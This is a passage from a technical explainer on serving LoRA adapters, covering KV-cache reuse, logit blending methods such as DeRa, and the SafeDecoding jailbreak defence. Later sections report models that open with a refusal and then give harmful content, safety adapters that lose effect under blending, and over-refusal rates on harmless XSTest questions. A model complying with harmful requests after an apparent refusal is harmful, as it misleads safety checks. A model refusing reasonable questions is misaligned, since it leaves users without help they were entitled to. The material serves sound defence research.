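5. If the base model needs to continue from text that includes the rating, the server runs those few tokens through the base weights first, because their cached vectors came from the adapted weights.

The paper proves that everything the network computes before the invocation sequence is identical with and without the adapter, because a token's vectors depend only on that token, the tokens before it and the weights applied to them, and none of those tokens passes through adapted weights. Training also processes the tokens before the invocation sequence without adapted weights, so a user still gets exactly the model that the developer trained and tested.

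Reusing the cache saves more computation as the text gets longer. With T cached tokens and n new ones, the work before the first output token grows with T × n, compared with (T + n)² for an ordinary adapter. For 8,000 cached tokens and 10 new ones, these values are 80,000 and about 64 million. The formulas leave out constant factors and much of the other work, so the measured gains were smaller. The adapter's step ran 2 to 7 times faster with 250-token prompts and, for most models, more than 20 times faster with the longest prompts.

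*Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (Li, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) builds the method into vLLM by leaving the adapter's ID out of the fingerprint for blocks before the invocation sequence. The base model and the adapter can then use each other's blocks for that part of the text. In the paper's tests, a 16-token response from an adapter arrived up to 58 times faster.

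The drawback is that an activated adapter can't change how the model represents the document. An ordinary LoRA adapter can put information it will need later into the keys and values of earlier tokens, while an activated adapter must use the ones the base model stored. Greenewald and colleagues suggest this is why activated adapters sometimes need a higher rank.

On seven tasks with four models each, activated adapters scored on average 0.6 percentage points lower than ordinary ones, and the median difference was zero. Individual results varied widely. With Llama 3.1 8B, switching from the ordinary adapter to the activated one lowered accuracy from 86% to 35% on a Hindi task and raised it from 52% to 89% on a task about writing questions. Greenewald and colleagues attribute the variation to small datasets and a limited search for training settings. That may well be right, but a developer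 converting one adapter can't rely on the average. Even a modest loss can matter for some uses. Greenewald and colleagues' activated detector for jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) caught 86.3% of attacks compared with 89.8% for the ordinary one, so it missed about a third more.

### Ordinary adapters on the base model's cache

Activated LoRA requires new training, and most existing adapters are ordinary ones. In an experiment published in September 2026, Rajput tested what happens when a server gives ordinary adapters the base model's cache. Rajput trained two rank-16 adapters for Qwen3-1.7B, one on school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset and one on answering questions from supplied passages. The base model processed all of the prompt except its last token, and the server then switched the adapter on for that token and the whole answer.

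| Test | Base model alone | Adapter with its own cache | Adapter with the base cache | Difference and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, % correct | 8.4 | 54.4 | 49.8 | −4.6 (−8.8 to −0.4) |
| Questions, 2K-token context | 42.7 | 69.4 | 62.8 | −6.6 (−10.5 to −2.7) |
| Questions, 8K-token context | 43.3 | 72.5 | 67.9 | −4.5 (−9.3 to +0.1) |

The question-answering scores are F1 scores, which measure how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. With the base cache, both adapters kept most of their benefit. The base model's very low GSM8K score without an adapter is partly an artefact, because all its answers hit the 160-token limit.

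The size of the loss is uncertain. A second maths adapter, trained from a different random starting point, lost only 0.8 points, with an interval from −5.0 to +3.2. The base cache had made the first adapter's answers longer, so 30% of them hit the original length limit, compared with 15% normally. Raising the limit to 320 tokens reduced that adapter's loss to 3.0 points, with an interval that also included zero. The question-answering adapter had no measurable loss with passages of only 700 tokens.

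The gain in speed is clearer. With an 8K-token context, reusing the base model's cache cut the time to first token from 486 to 30 milliseconds. That excludes the 417 milliseconds the base model needed to build the cache, so a single adapter gains little unless the cache already exists. Ten adapters working one after another on the same text would need about 0.7 seconds to reach their first tokens, including the time to build the cache, compared with nearly 4.9 seconds without reuse. The complete answer doesn't always arrive sooner, however. GSM8K answers took 3.1 seconds with the base cache and 2.8 without it, because the answers generated with the cache were longer.

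Rajput tested one small model on two tasks, and does not claim that reuse preserves quality, that the loss has a typical size or that maths adapters lose more than question-answering ones. Rajput also gives no rule for how much of the prompt an adapter should process itself. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, accuracy changed by +2.2 points when the adapter processed the worked examples and the question, −3.8 when it processed only the question, and −1.0 when it processed only the last token, but none of the three intervals clearly excluded zero. The software copied the cached text for each adapter instead of sharing one copy, so Rajput claims no saving from shared memory.

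In *LRAgent*, Jeon, Ha and Kim (2026) found losses of a similar size in larger models. They trained three adapters each for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, one to plan, one to use search tools and one to review the result. The three adapters took turns adding to the same text. When the adapters shared one cache completely, average accuracy on two sets of questions fell by 2.5 to 5.3 points.

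For the same text, the values cached under different adapters had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 in one model and 0.92 in the other, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. But the parts contributed by the adapters themselves had a similarity close to zero. Sharing the whole cache therefore kept what the adapters had in common and replaced the small part that made each one different.

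Jeon and colleagues used this to build a better approximation. Their server shares the part of each value that comes from the base weights and stores the vector A x, which has only r entries, for each adapter. It multiplies A x by B when it needs the full adapter part. The average loss then fell to at most 0.7 points. The method is still approximate because the shared part is computed from one adapter's x, and the other adapters' x would differ slightly. It also saves much more memory than time, since the server still has to run the text through most of the network for each new adapter to obtain its A x.

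An ordinary adapter running on another model's cache is therefore a new combination, and the tests of its two components don't cover it. Both experiments measured accuracy on questions, so they don't show whether a safety adapter would lose many of its refusals in this arrangement or none. An operator would have to test the adapter with the cache it will use.

### Updating an adapter during a conversation

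The same mismatch can arise with a single adapter if its developer updates it while conversations are open. Some agents (models that carry out long tasks by using tools) keep learning from their interactions, so an adapter may change many times during one session. The stored keys and values then come from the old version, while the new version processes later tokens. Some reinforcement learning set-ups update adapters continuously while the server runs, so vLLM can load updated weights under an adapter's existing name. If blocks from the old version stayed in the cache under an unchanged ID, new requests could match them, so the operator should ensure that each update also clears those blocks.

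Running the full history through the updated model fixes the problem but can be slow. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LiveLoRA*, avoid this by restricting where the adapter can act. They put it only in the last of the model's blocks, so everything below that block stays the same in every version and the input u to its attention layer never changes for a given token. They also keep the matrix A fixed for keys and values and let updates change only B. The server stores W u and the short vector A u for every token, and after an update it computes

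new value = W u + s B_new (A u)

In the earlier example, W u is (5, 1) and A u is 2, so the old B of (0.5, 2) gave a value of (6, 5). If an update changes B to (1, −1), the server can compute the new value, (5, 1) + (2, −2) = (7, −1), without the token or the lower layers. It updates keys the same way, with an extra step to encode the token's position. Finally, it runs the latest token through the last block again to get new logits.

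Huang and colleagues prove that, in exact arithmetic, the next-token probabilities then equal those from processing the full history with the new adapter, and that they stay equal for any continuation. The proof assumes that the model carries only the KV cache from one token to the next and that nothing outside the adapter changes. The words already in the conversation do not change, including any that the old version generated and the new one would not have.

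For 32 open conversations of 8,000 tokens each on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, this made updates about 69 times faster than reprocessing. The saving in total time was much smaller, because most of that time goes to generating tokens, which the method doesn't speed up. Storing the extra vectors slows generation by less than 1% compared with an otherwise equivalent server. Total time fell by 16% with an update every 32 tokens and by 4% with one every 128. The researchers estimate that the advantage disappears at around 600 tokens between updates. They also used random changes in place of trained updates, so the experiment doesn't show whether an adapter confined to the last block can learn enough to be useful. Thinking Machines got better results from adapters on all layers, which is a reason for some doubt.

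### When the base model changes

A new version of the base model invalidates its existing adapters as well as the cache. An adapter's B and A were trained for the old W, so attaching them to a new W produces a model that nobody has trained or tested, even if the matrix dimensions still match.

Apple dealt with this by tying each adapter to a version of its software. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* describes a toolkit for adapting the language model built into iPhones and Macs. Each version of the toolkit works only with a range of operating systems, and developers had to train a separate adapter for every version they wanted to support. The system also checked that an adapter matched the base model. In August 2025 a developer reported on the Apple Developer Forums that the system had refused to load a successfully trained adapter, with an error that it was incompatible with the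 current base model.

That failure is much safer than a server loading the wrong adapter without reporting an error, but developers still have to retrain and retest. Apple has since dropped the arrangement. The last version of the toolkit does not work with version 27 of the operating systems or later, and when a developer asked about a replacement in the forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, the reply was that Apple no longer supports adapters from that version on.

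## Blending the next-token probabilities of two models

A server that sends each request to a single model can offer only the behaviours developers trained into its models. An operator may want something in between, such as a chatbot that refuses more often than the base model but less often than the adapted one. One way to get this is to run both models on the same text and average their next-token probabilities. Blending leaves both models' weights unchanged, so it avoids the unpredictable effects of running an adapter at half scale. Its weakness is that it averages separately at each token, so it doesn't directly control the whole answer the user reads.

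### Linear and geometric mixtures

Suppose a user asks for something dangerous and a model can begin its answer only with "Sure" or "Sorry". The base model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.9 and "Sorry" 0.1. With a safety adapter attached, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. Let w be the weight the operator puts on the adapted model.

A linear mixture is a weighted average of the probabilities:

linear(token) = (1 − w) × base(token) + w × adapted(token)

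At w = 0.5, "Sure" gets 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55.

A geometric mixture is a weighted average of the log-probabilities, which the system then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Written without logarithms, it is

geometric(token) = base(token)^(1−w) × adapted(token)^w / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerator over all tokens. At w = 0.5 the numerator is √(0.9 × 0.2) = 0.424 for "Sure" and √(0.1 × 0.8) = 0.283 for "Sorry". Dividing each by their sum gives 0.60 and 0.40.

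Applying a softmax to the average of the two models' logits gives the same next-token probabilities as applying it to the average of their log-probabilities. In each model, a token's log-probability is its logit minus a number that is the same for every token, and the softmax cancels any such number.

| Weight w | "Sorry", linear | "Sorry", geometric |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
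| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.50 (impossible) | 0.993 |

The last row shows why people use geometric mixtures to exaggerate an adapter's effect. At w = 2 the numerator becomes adapted² / base, which is 0.04/0.9 = 0.044 for "Sure" and 0.64/0.1 = 6.4 for "Sorry". The blend therefore opens with "Sorry" more often than the adapted model does.

Linear and geometric mixtures differ most when one model gives a token almost no probability. If the base model gives a harmful opening a probability of 0.5 and the adapted model gives it 0.0001, an equal linear mixture still produces it 25% of the time, while an equal geometric mixture produces it about 1% of the time. Chan, Liu and colleagues explain this in terms of KL divergence in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026). The geometric mixture minimises the weighted sum of KL(mixture‖model) over the two models, which heavily penalises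 producing anything that is very unlikely under either model. The linear mixture minimises the weighted sum of KL(model‖mixture), which penalises leaving out anything that either model would produce.

In a geometric mixture, either model can therefore make a token very unlikely by assigning it a probability near zero. This helps when the safety adapter does so for a harmful opening, but the mixture can also suppress a refusal because the base model would almost never write it.

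### Earlier methods that combine logits

*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) mentions work from 2015 that improved machine translation by merging in the predictions of a language model trained on a single language. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale, 2026) briefly describes two later methods that are closer to blending with an adapter.

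DExperts (2021) adds the logits of an "expert" model to those of a base model and subtracts the logits of an "anti-expert". If the expert is trained on polite text and the anti-expert on abuse, the output should be more polite than the base model's. Contrastive decoding (2023) limits the choice to plausible tokens and picks the one whose log-probability under a strong model most exceeds its log-probability under a weaker model.

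The restriction to plausible tokens is necessary because a difference of log-probabilities depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose the strong model gives a sensible word a probability of 0.6 and the weak model gives it 0.3, a ratio of 2. A bizarre word with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.000001 has a ratio of 1,000, so without the restriction it would score much higher. Geometric mixtures with w above 1 have the same problem in a milder form.

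### From a reward to averaged logits

Liu and colleagues showed that a geometric mixture of two models can stand in for a third model that nobody has trained. Their method, decoding-time realignment (DeRa), builds on a common way of training chat models on human preferences. A reward r(y) scores each possible answer y, and training tries to make the adapted model's reward high without moving it too far from the base model it started as.

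1. Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty, β × KL(model‖base). A large β keeps the model close to the base model.
2. The best possible model is adapted(y) = base(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z. To check this, solve the formula for r(y) and substitute it into the objective. For any model, the objective then equals β ln Z − β × KL(model‖adapted). That is largest when the divergence is zero, so this choice is the maximum.
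3. With a different penalty, β/w, the best model is proportional to base(y) × exp(r(y)/β)^w.
4. Step 2 also implies that exp(r(y)/β) = Z × adapted(y) / base(y). Substituting this into step 3 removes the reward and leaves base(y)^(1−w) × adapted(y)^w, up to a constant. This is the geometric mixture of the two models.
5. The system applies the same rule at each token instead of to whole answers, so it draws the next token from softmax((1 − w) × base logits + w × adapted logits).

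If a developer trained the adapter with a penalty of β = 0.1, setting w = 2 approximates training with a penalty of 0.05, and setting w = 0.5 approximates training with a penalty of 0.2. The developer can therefore try different penalties without retraining the adapter for each one.

Steps 1 to 4 are exact if the adapted model is the best possible one. In practice, training stops before reaching that optimum, and an adapter of limited rank may be unable to represent it. Step 5 is an approximation even with perfect training.

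### Adapters trained without a reward

Many adapters learn from example texts and never receive a reward. The algebra still works in reverse. For any adapted model, one can define a reward

r(y) = β × ln( adapted(y) / base(y) )

and the adapted model is then exactly the optimum for it, as long as the base model gives some probability to everything the adapted model can write. Zhu and colleagues use this result, which comes from earlier work by Rafailov and colleagues, to justify blending models trained on examples. At the level of whole answers, a blend with weight w is the best model for the implied reward under a penalty of β/w.

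In the earlier example with β = 1, the implied reward is −1.50 for "Sure" and 2.08 for "Sorry", which is presumably what the developer of a safety adapter wanted. In other cases, the implied reward may favour behaviour that nobody wanted. If a hospital trains an adapter on discharge letters that all end with one ward's telephone number, the implied reward favours printing that number, and raising w to 2 makes the blend more likely to print it. Similarly, if training an adapter on insecure code also makes the model hostile, the implied reward favours hostility.

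The result shows how the weight w affects the adapter's preferences, whatever they are. It is not evidence that the adapter does anything useful, because every model is optimal for its own implied reward.

### What a token-by-token blend misses

The approximation in step 5 can introduce a large error. Suppose an answer has two tokens. Both models choose A or B as the first token with probability 0.5 each. After A, the base model chooses x with probability 0.9 and the adapted model chooses x with probability 0.1. Otherwise, they choose y. After B, both models choose x or y with probability 0.5 each.

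| Answer | Base | Adapted | Geometric blend of whole answers | Geometric blend at each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A x | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| A y | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| B x | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |
| B y | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |

With equal weights, the blend of whole answers begins with A only 37.5% of the time, because the models disagree about everything that can follow A. The token-level blend begins with A half the time, because both models give A and B equal probability as the first token and the blend doesn't account for later tokens when choosing it.

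The token-level blend loses the sum Z that it divides by at each step. After A, that sum is √(0.9 × 0.1) + √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.6, and after B it is 1. An exact blend would multiply the weights of the first choice by these sums, giving A a weight of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and B a weight of 0.5. In a long answer, the sums from each step multiply together. If the models disagreed this much at each of ten tokens after A, A's weight would be multiplied by 0.6 to the power of ten, or about 0.006. The exact blend would then almost never choose A, while the token-level blend would still choose it half the time. In general, calculating the exact factor requires summing over every possible continuation, which is infeasible for answers of normal length.

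Chan and colleagues used GPT-2 to show how blending next-token probabilities differs from blending the probabilities of whole answers. In place of two models, they used one model with two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". A geometric mixture of the two should favour people who are both physicists and authors. The team generated 200 completions and scored each under both blends. Compared with the answer-level blend, the token-level blend gave too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". Words like "a" are common after both prompts, so a vague completion scores well at the start even though few complete answers of that kind are likely under both.

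As a check, they scored the same completions with the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". The answer-level scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the scores from this direct prompt, while the token-level scores had a correlation of 0.090, statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is one small experiment on an old model, and predictions from two different prompts may differ more than those from a base model and its adapter. Still, it shows that the gap can determine the subject of a blend's output.

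Chan and colleagues reduce the gap with sequential Monte Carlo, which builds several partial answers in parallel. At each step, the method extends every partial answer by a token and updates a weight that measures how well it fits the answer-level blend. When the weights become very uneven, the method copies the promising partial answers and drops the others. In the example above, answers beginning with A would end with a weight of 0.6 and those beginning with B with a weight of 1, which gives A the correct share of 37.5% on average over many samples. The method becomes exact only as the number of partial answers goes to infinity. The main experiments used ten, which required far more computation than an ordinary blend.

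Those experiments combined pairs of prompts or pairs of chat models. Closer approximations to the answer-level geometric mixture were mostly associated with higher accuracy. For linear mixtures, the relationship was weak and mostly negative.

The token-level rule is exact when at most one specialised model differs from the base model at any position. Kumar and colleagues multiply the base model's probabilities by the ratio specialised/base for each of several specialised models. In their simplest example, one model copies a text but changes every A to B, and another changes every C to D. Wherever one of them differs from the base model, the other's ratio is 1, so the result already sums to one at every token and no information is lost. A refusal adapter and a style adapter that both affect the first word of an answer would not meet this condition.

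### Answers that contradict themselves

A token-level blend can also produce answers that neither model would give. Suppose a patient asks whether it is safe to take two medicines together. One model always answers "Yes, safe" and the other "No, dangerous", and each would give the same second word whatever the first word was. With equal weights, a token-level linear mixture chooses "Yes" or "No" with probability 0.5 each and then, independently, "safe" or "dangerous" with probability 0.5 each, so half the answers are "Yes, dangerous" or "No, safe".

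A linear mixture of whole answers avoids this problem. To sample from it, the system picks one of the two models at random and lets it write the whole answer. That needs only one model per answer, but each user gets one of the two original behaviours. The system can get the same result token by token if it scales each model's weight by the probability that model has given to the text so far. After "Yes", the second model's weight would drop to zero.

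Geometric mixtures don't solve this even when applied to whole answers. If each model follows its usual pattern with probability 0.99 at each of the two words, only 2% of its own answers are contradictory. But "Yes, safe" is very likely under one model and very unlikely under the other, while "Yes, dangerous" is fairly unlikely under both. Multiplying the two models' probabilities gives the same result for both answers, so half the blended answers are again contradictory.

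Real language models take earlier words into account, which makes contradictions rarer. If the second model, after reading "Yes", continued with "safe" four times out of five, and the first model did the equivalent after "No", the token-level linear mixture would contradict itself in 10% of answers. Models that disagree strongly may therefore blend quite smoothly if each can continue the other's sentences. The position the answer takes would then depend largely on a random choice early in the text.

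Liu and colleagues published an example of a related pattern. They blended versions of the chat model Zephyr-7b from before and after preference training, and asked how to make a fake credit card. The answer included steps at w = 0 and a strong warning against the idea at w = 1. At w = 1/6, it began with disapproval of criminal activity, followed by a general overview of how to do it. This single example can't show whether blending caused the mixed answer, because a model trained with six times the penalty might have answered the same way.

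*ALIGNBEAM* (2026) mixes a safety model's logits into another model's for the first few tokens, after which the other model finishes alone. SafeDecoding, an earlier method, also concentrates on the start of the answer. With only six mixed tokens, one maths model gave answers in which it refused and then complied, so *ALIGNBEAM* uses twenty for that model.

### How well DeRa imitates retrained models

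Liu and colleagues tested DeRa by training models at several penalties and comparing them with blends made from a single trained model. In the first, deliberately simple test, a small model learned to write news summaries with a reward that depended only on whether the length was between 40 and 50 tokens. The blends earned about the same reward as the retrained models and produced a similar spread of lengths. In both cases, the summaries got worse as the reward went up, because the reward didn't measure quality.

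The second test used a larger model that summarised Reddit posts, with weights from 0.5 to 10. The language model PaLM 2 judged pairs of summaries of 1,000 posts. The blends' win rates were close to those of the retrained models, even for weights above 1, and both indicated that the original penalty had been too strong. The results were less favourable when Liu and colleagues checked how often a model gave a higher average log-probability to the summary that people had preferred. The blends matched the retrained models at low weights, but the gap grew as the weight increased. Two models can have similar win rates against the same opponent without writing similar texts.

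In the Zephyr experiments, Liu and colleagues used blending to choose a training setting with little compute. Blends with weights from 0 to 2 suggested that w = 0.5 would score nearly as well as the original model on MT-Bench, a conversation test in which GPT-4 marks the answers out of 10. They then trained a single new model with twice the penalty, so the final model needed no blending. It scored 7.23 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.37 for the original, but its accuracy on school maths problems was 30.0% instead of 12.7%. Before preference training, the model had reached 36.5% on the maths problems.

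They also tried averaging the two models' weights instead of their logits, which corresponds to running an adapter at partial scale. This worked, but it scored lower on MT-Bench than blending the logits. The two methods can give different results, as with the threshold unit described earlier, which outputs 0 at half scale even though its outputs in the two full models average 0.3. However, weight averaging needs only one model at run time.

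Large weights degraded the text. At w = 10, the answer about fake credit cards was still a warning, but words ran together. In another example, Liu and colleagues used LoRA to train a version of PaLM 2 to rewrite lists of arguments as natural prose without adding anything. At w = 0.011, the blend added a claim about low-income borrowers to a text on student debt. At w = 2, it used only the arguments supplied, and at w = 5, it copied them word for word and inserted stray characters.

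This probably happens for the same reason that contrastive decoding needs a filter. Suppose an ordinary word has a probability of 0.5 in the base model and 0.6 in the adapted model, while a strange one has 0.0001 and 0.001. At w = 2, their relative weights are 0.72 and 0.01, so the ordinary word is usually chosen. But each further unit of w multiplies the strange word's weight by 10 and the ordinary word's by only 1.2, so the strange word becomes more likely once w passes about 4. At w = 10, it is more than 300,000 times as likely. A language model's estimates are also least reliable for tiny probabilities, so a high w amplifies errors that would normally go unnoticed.

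### The cost of running two models

Blending logits roughly doubles decoding time and memory, according to Liu and colleagues. Both models must process the prompt and every token of the answer.

With a LoRA adapter, blending can take less memory and time, because the server needs only one copy of the base weights and can run both models in one batch. On a GPU with spare capacity, a blended answer might arrive almost as quickly as an ordinary one. But each blended answer takes up two places in the batch, so a busy server can handle only about half as many answers.

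The two models also need separate KV caches. Based on Rajput's measurement for Qwen3-1.7B, two full caches for 8,192 tokens would use nearly 1.9 gigabytes.

*Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) combines the two versions in one network. The researchers copied the model's bottom layer, put the copy in front of the original layers and trained only the copy on human preferences. At run time, the text follows two paths, one through the new layer and one that skips it, and the system blends their logits at the end. This avoids storing a second model, but both paths still run through all the remaining layers and need their own caches. Zhu and colleagues developed the design further under the name InRa and report that joining the two paths in the early layers often made the model repeat strings such as "!!!!!".

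In their results, the same weight can have very different effects on different skills. The table gives scores for Qwen2.5-7B. Arena-Hard measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answers to those of a reference model.

| Weight w | Arena-Hard, % | MT-Bench, second turn | School maths, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3 | 7.01 | 82.2 |
| 0.5 | 30.5 | 7.53 | 77.8 |
| 1 | 45.1 | 6.70 | 72.7 |
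| 1.5 | 50.8 | 5.94 | 69.0 |
| 2 | 50.3 | 5.58 | 65.5 |

More weight on the trained path made single answers more appealing to the judge but worsened replies to follow-up questions. Zhu and colleagues point out that the preference data contained only single-turn conversations. The implied reward apparently included an unintended preference against good follow-up answers. With Llama-3.1-8B, the maths score instead rose from 57.0% at w = 0 to 60.7% at w = 1, then fell to 54.7% at w = 2.

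Negative weights can also be useful. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained the extra layer to make a reasoning model give short solutions. A negative weight pushed the model away from them, and the best setting raised average accuracy on three sets of maths problems by nearly 4% over the original model.

They also compared ordinary DeRa at w = 2 with fully trained models. On Arena-Hard, it raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B from 45.5% to 58.0% and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 26.2% to 36.3%, but the score of a smaller Qwen model, with 1.5 billion weights, fell from 15.6% to 9.9%. On a second benchmark, the reported DeRa scores for two unrelated small models are identical to the second decimal place. This looks like a copying error, so the figures for small models deserve some caution.

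Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's probabilities, removes the need to run two models at inference time. Zhu and colleagues used a blend of two reasoning models as the teacher and trained a single student model for only 200 steps. The starting model had 1.5 billion weights and wrote very long solutions, while the second model in the blend had learned to be briefer. A student trained on the blend at w = 1.5 used 37% fewer tokens than the starting model, compared with 34% for the briefer model, with equal or better accuracy on all three test sets. Repeating the procedure saved more tokens, but the second repetition cut accuracy on one set of competition problems from 29% to 15%. The student is a new model that only approximates the blend, so a developer would have to test it separately.

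### Blending image models

At each denoising step, a diffusion model has a probability distribution for the slightly less noisy picture, which takes the place of next-token probabilities. In most systems this distribution is a bell curve centred on a predicted picture. A geometric mixture of two bell curves with the same width is another bell curve of that width, centred on the weighted average of their centres. The system therefore only has to take the weighted average of the two models' predictions to get the geometric mixture. For example, if the two curves for one pixel are centred on 0 and 4, an equal geometric mixture is centred on 2, whereas a linear mixture has separate peaks near 0 and 4 when the curves are narrow.

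In *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025) average the outputs of a base model and a model trained with a reward, using a weight w. They argue that this weight has the same effect as changing the penalty from β to β/w. They tested this on an artificial model that generates single numbers, 70% near −2.5 and 30% near 2.5, with a reward for larger numbers. Under the formula, the share near 2.5 should rise to about 70% at w = 1 and 93% at w = 2. The samples closely followed the predicted curves. However, the derivation covers only the end of the denoising process, where almost no noise is left, so for complex pictures the method is an approximation, much like DeRa's token-by-token rule.

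In *DeRaDiff*, Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026) made a more demanding comparison using the image generator SDXL. They trained versions at six penalties from 500 to 10,000 and used blends based on one version to imitate the others. Three automatic scores estimated how much people would like a picture or how well it matched its prompt. For weights between 0 and 1, the average error was below 0.5% of the score in every case.

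These percentages are less impressive than they sound because the scores hardly vary between models. PickScore, which predicts human preferences, ranged only from 0.2273 to 0.2314 across the six trained versions. For weights up to 1, the average error was about a quarter of the standard deviation between models, which is still good. For w = 4, where the version trained at 2,000 was used to approximate the one trained at 500, the error was 0.0030, or nearly three quarters of that range.

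Blending towards the base model was more successful. A version trained with too weak a penalty had learned to score well on the reward while producing worse pictures, and blending it with the base model at a low weight recovered much of the detail and style of a better-trained version. Manujith and colleagues warn that some blended pictures may not look like those from the retrained model even when their scores are close. Blending also requires running both models at every denoising step, while training SDXL at one penalty took about 336 GPU hours. As with the Zephyr models, the researchers suggest using blends to find a promising range of penalties and then training only within that range.

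## Blending in a safety adapter for the first tokens of an answer

Blending two models throughout an answer takes two passes per token, and an adapter trained to refuse can make ordinary answers worse if it influences every word. Using the safety adapter only at the start of the answer takes less computation, and the first few tokens usually determine whether the model helps or refuses. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, blended the models for just the first two tokens and greatly reduced harmful answers from several chat models of the time. However, the base model writes the rest of the answer and may still comply with a harmful request after an initial refusal.

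### How SafeDecoding works

Xu and colleagues started from an observation about jailbroken models. Even when "Sure" is by far the most probable first token, words that could begin a refusal, such as "I", "Sorry" and "As", are still near the top of the ranking. A blend only has to promote them. The method has these steps:

1. The base model answers 36 harmful queries from 18 categories, twice each. GPT-4 picks out the clear refusals, which leaves at most 72 examples.
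2. The developer trains a rank-16 LoRA adapter on those examples, which takes less than a minute.
3. When a user sends a request, both the base model and the adapted model process it.
4. The system goes down both models' rankings in parallel until at least five tokens appear in both lists. Only these tokens remain as candidates.
5. Each candidate gets the score base + a × (adapted − base), where base and adapted are its probabilities under the two models and a = 3. The system normalises the scores and chooses a token.
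6. After two tokens chosen in this way, the base model finishes the answer alone with greedy decoding.

Training the adapter on the base model's own refusals keeps the two models' token rankings similar. Xu and colleagues warn that public training sets can shift the first tokens so far that the shared candidates include ungrammatical or meaningless tokens.

In the earlier example, the base model gave "Sure" 0.9 and "Sorry" 0.1, while the adapted model gave them 0.2 and 0.8. The scores are then

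score(Sure) = 0.9 + 3 × (0.2 − 0.9) = −1.2

score(Sorry) = 0.1 + 3 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 2.2

The formula is the linear mixture from the previous section with a weight of 3, which is large enough that the resulting scores are no longer probabilities. The two scores already sum to one, so dividing them by their sum changes nothing. Xu and colleagues write only that they normalise the values, without explaining how they handle negative ones. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, mention a softmax as one way to normalise them. For these scores, a softmax gives "Sorry" a probability of 97%, while setting negative scores to zero would give it 100%.

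A greedy decoder picks "Sorry" either way, so the gap in the description matters only for sampling, where it could matter a lot. Suppose both models agree on a harmless request and give one token a probability of 0.96 and four others 0.01 each. The formula returns the same five numbers, but a softmax over them would reduce the most likely token's probability to 39%. Anyone who uses the method with sampling therefore needs to check whether the software applies a softmax at this step.

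The weight of 3 also makes refusals easy to trigger. If the only possible tokens are "Sure" and "Sorry", and the base model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.1, greedy decoding of the blend picks "Sorry" when the adapted model gives it a probability above about 0.23. The blend can therefore refuse even when each model, decoded greedily by itself, would say "Sure".

### Results on the chat models of 2023

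Xu and colleagues ran their main tests on two open chat models, Vicuna and Llama 2, each with seven billion weights. They tried six kinds of jailbreak and two sets of plainly worded harmful questions.

| Measure | Vicuna, before → after | Llama 2, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, six jailbreaks | 40–100% → 0–9% | 0–32% → 0–4% |
| Harmful answers, plain questions | 8% and 17% → 0% and 1% | 0% and 2% → 0% and 1% |
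| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 6.70 → 6.63 | 6.38 → 6.07 |
| Extra time per token | 7% | 3% |

The blend did better than the safety adapter alone. With the adapter attached for the whole answer, Vicuna refused even harmless prompts and its MT-Bench score fell to 3.46. On four of the jailbreaks, Vicuna with the adapter still gave harmful answers to 8%, 8%, 18% and 0% of prompts, compared with 4%, 0%, 4% and 0% for the blend. The blend exaggerates the adapter's tendency to refuse at the start of the answer, then removes the adapter so that it has little effect on the rest.

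The extra time is small because the second model contributes to only two tokens. But it still has to process the whole prompt, so the overhead would probably be larger for a long document followed by a short answer.

Results were weaker on Dolphin, a deliberately uncensored version of Llama 2. On plain harmful questions, its rates fell from 90% to 66% and from 89% to 51%. On one jailbreak, the rate was 100% with or without the blend.

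These figures are mostly of historical interest because the models are several generations old and the attacks were not designed to defeat this defence.

### Refusals that turn into compliance

In 31 of 250 responses, or about one in eight, the model first refused a harmful request and then agreed to it, though Xu and colleagues describe such cases as rare. In their example, the chat model Guanaco apologises that it can't write a requested story because it is only an AI assistant. It then begins the next sentence with "However" and gives an overview of the same harmful plot.

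The method's main safety measure can miss this failure because it counts an answer as safe if it contains any phrase from a list that includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", whatever follows. On one jailbreak, only 2% of Guanaco's answers counted as harmful by this measure, but GPT-4 gave its answers an average harm score of 2.54 on a scale from 1 to 5. Vicuna's average harm scores stayed between 1.00 and 1.44, so the problem seems to have been much smaller for that model.

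The failure occurs because the adapter affects only the first tokens. Two tokens may cover no more than "I am", and after that the base model generates every token with the same probabilities it would assign without an adapter, given the same text. It usually continues an apology with a refusal, because such texts normally continue that way, but nothing in the method makes it do so. If it had even a 3% chance of switching to compliance after each of four sentences, about 11% of its refusals would end in compliance.

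The same thing probably happens with harmless requests. Wang and colleagues tested Llama 2 on XSTest, which includes harmless questions on sensitive-sounding topics. With SafeDecoding, the share of questions wrongly refused was 65.6% when measured by counting refusal phrases, but 28.4% when a judge model read the answers. Without any defence, the figures were 26.8% and 20.0%. The much wider gap with SafeDecoding suggests that many of the blended answers opened with an apology and then helped anyway. That is better than refusing a reasonable question, but it would seem odd to the user.

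### Why the first tokens matter so much

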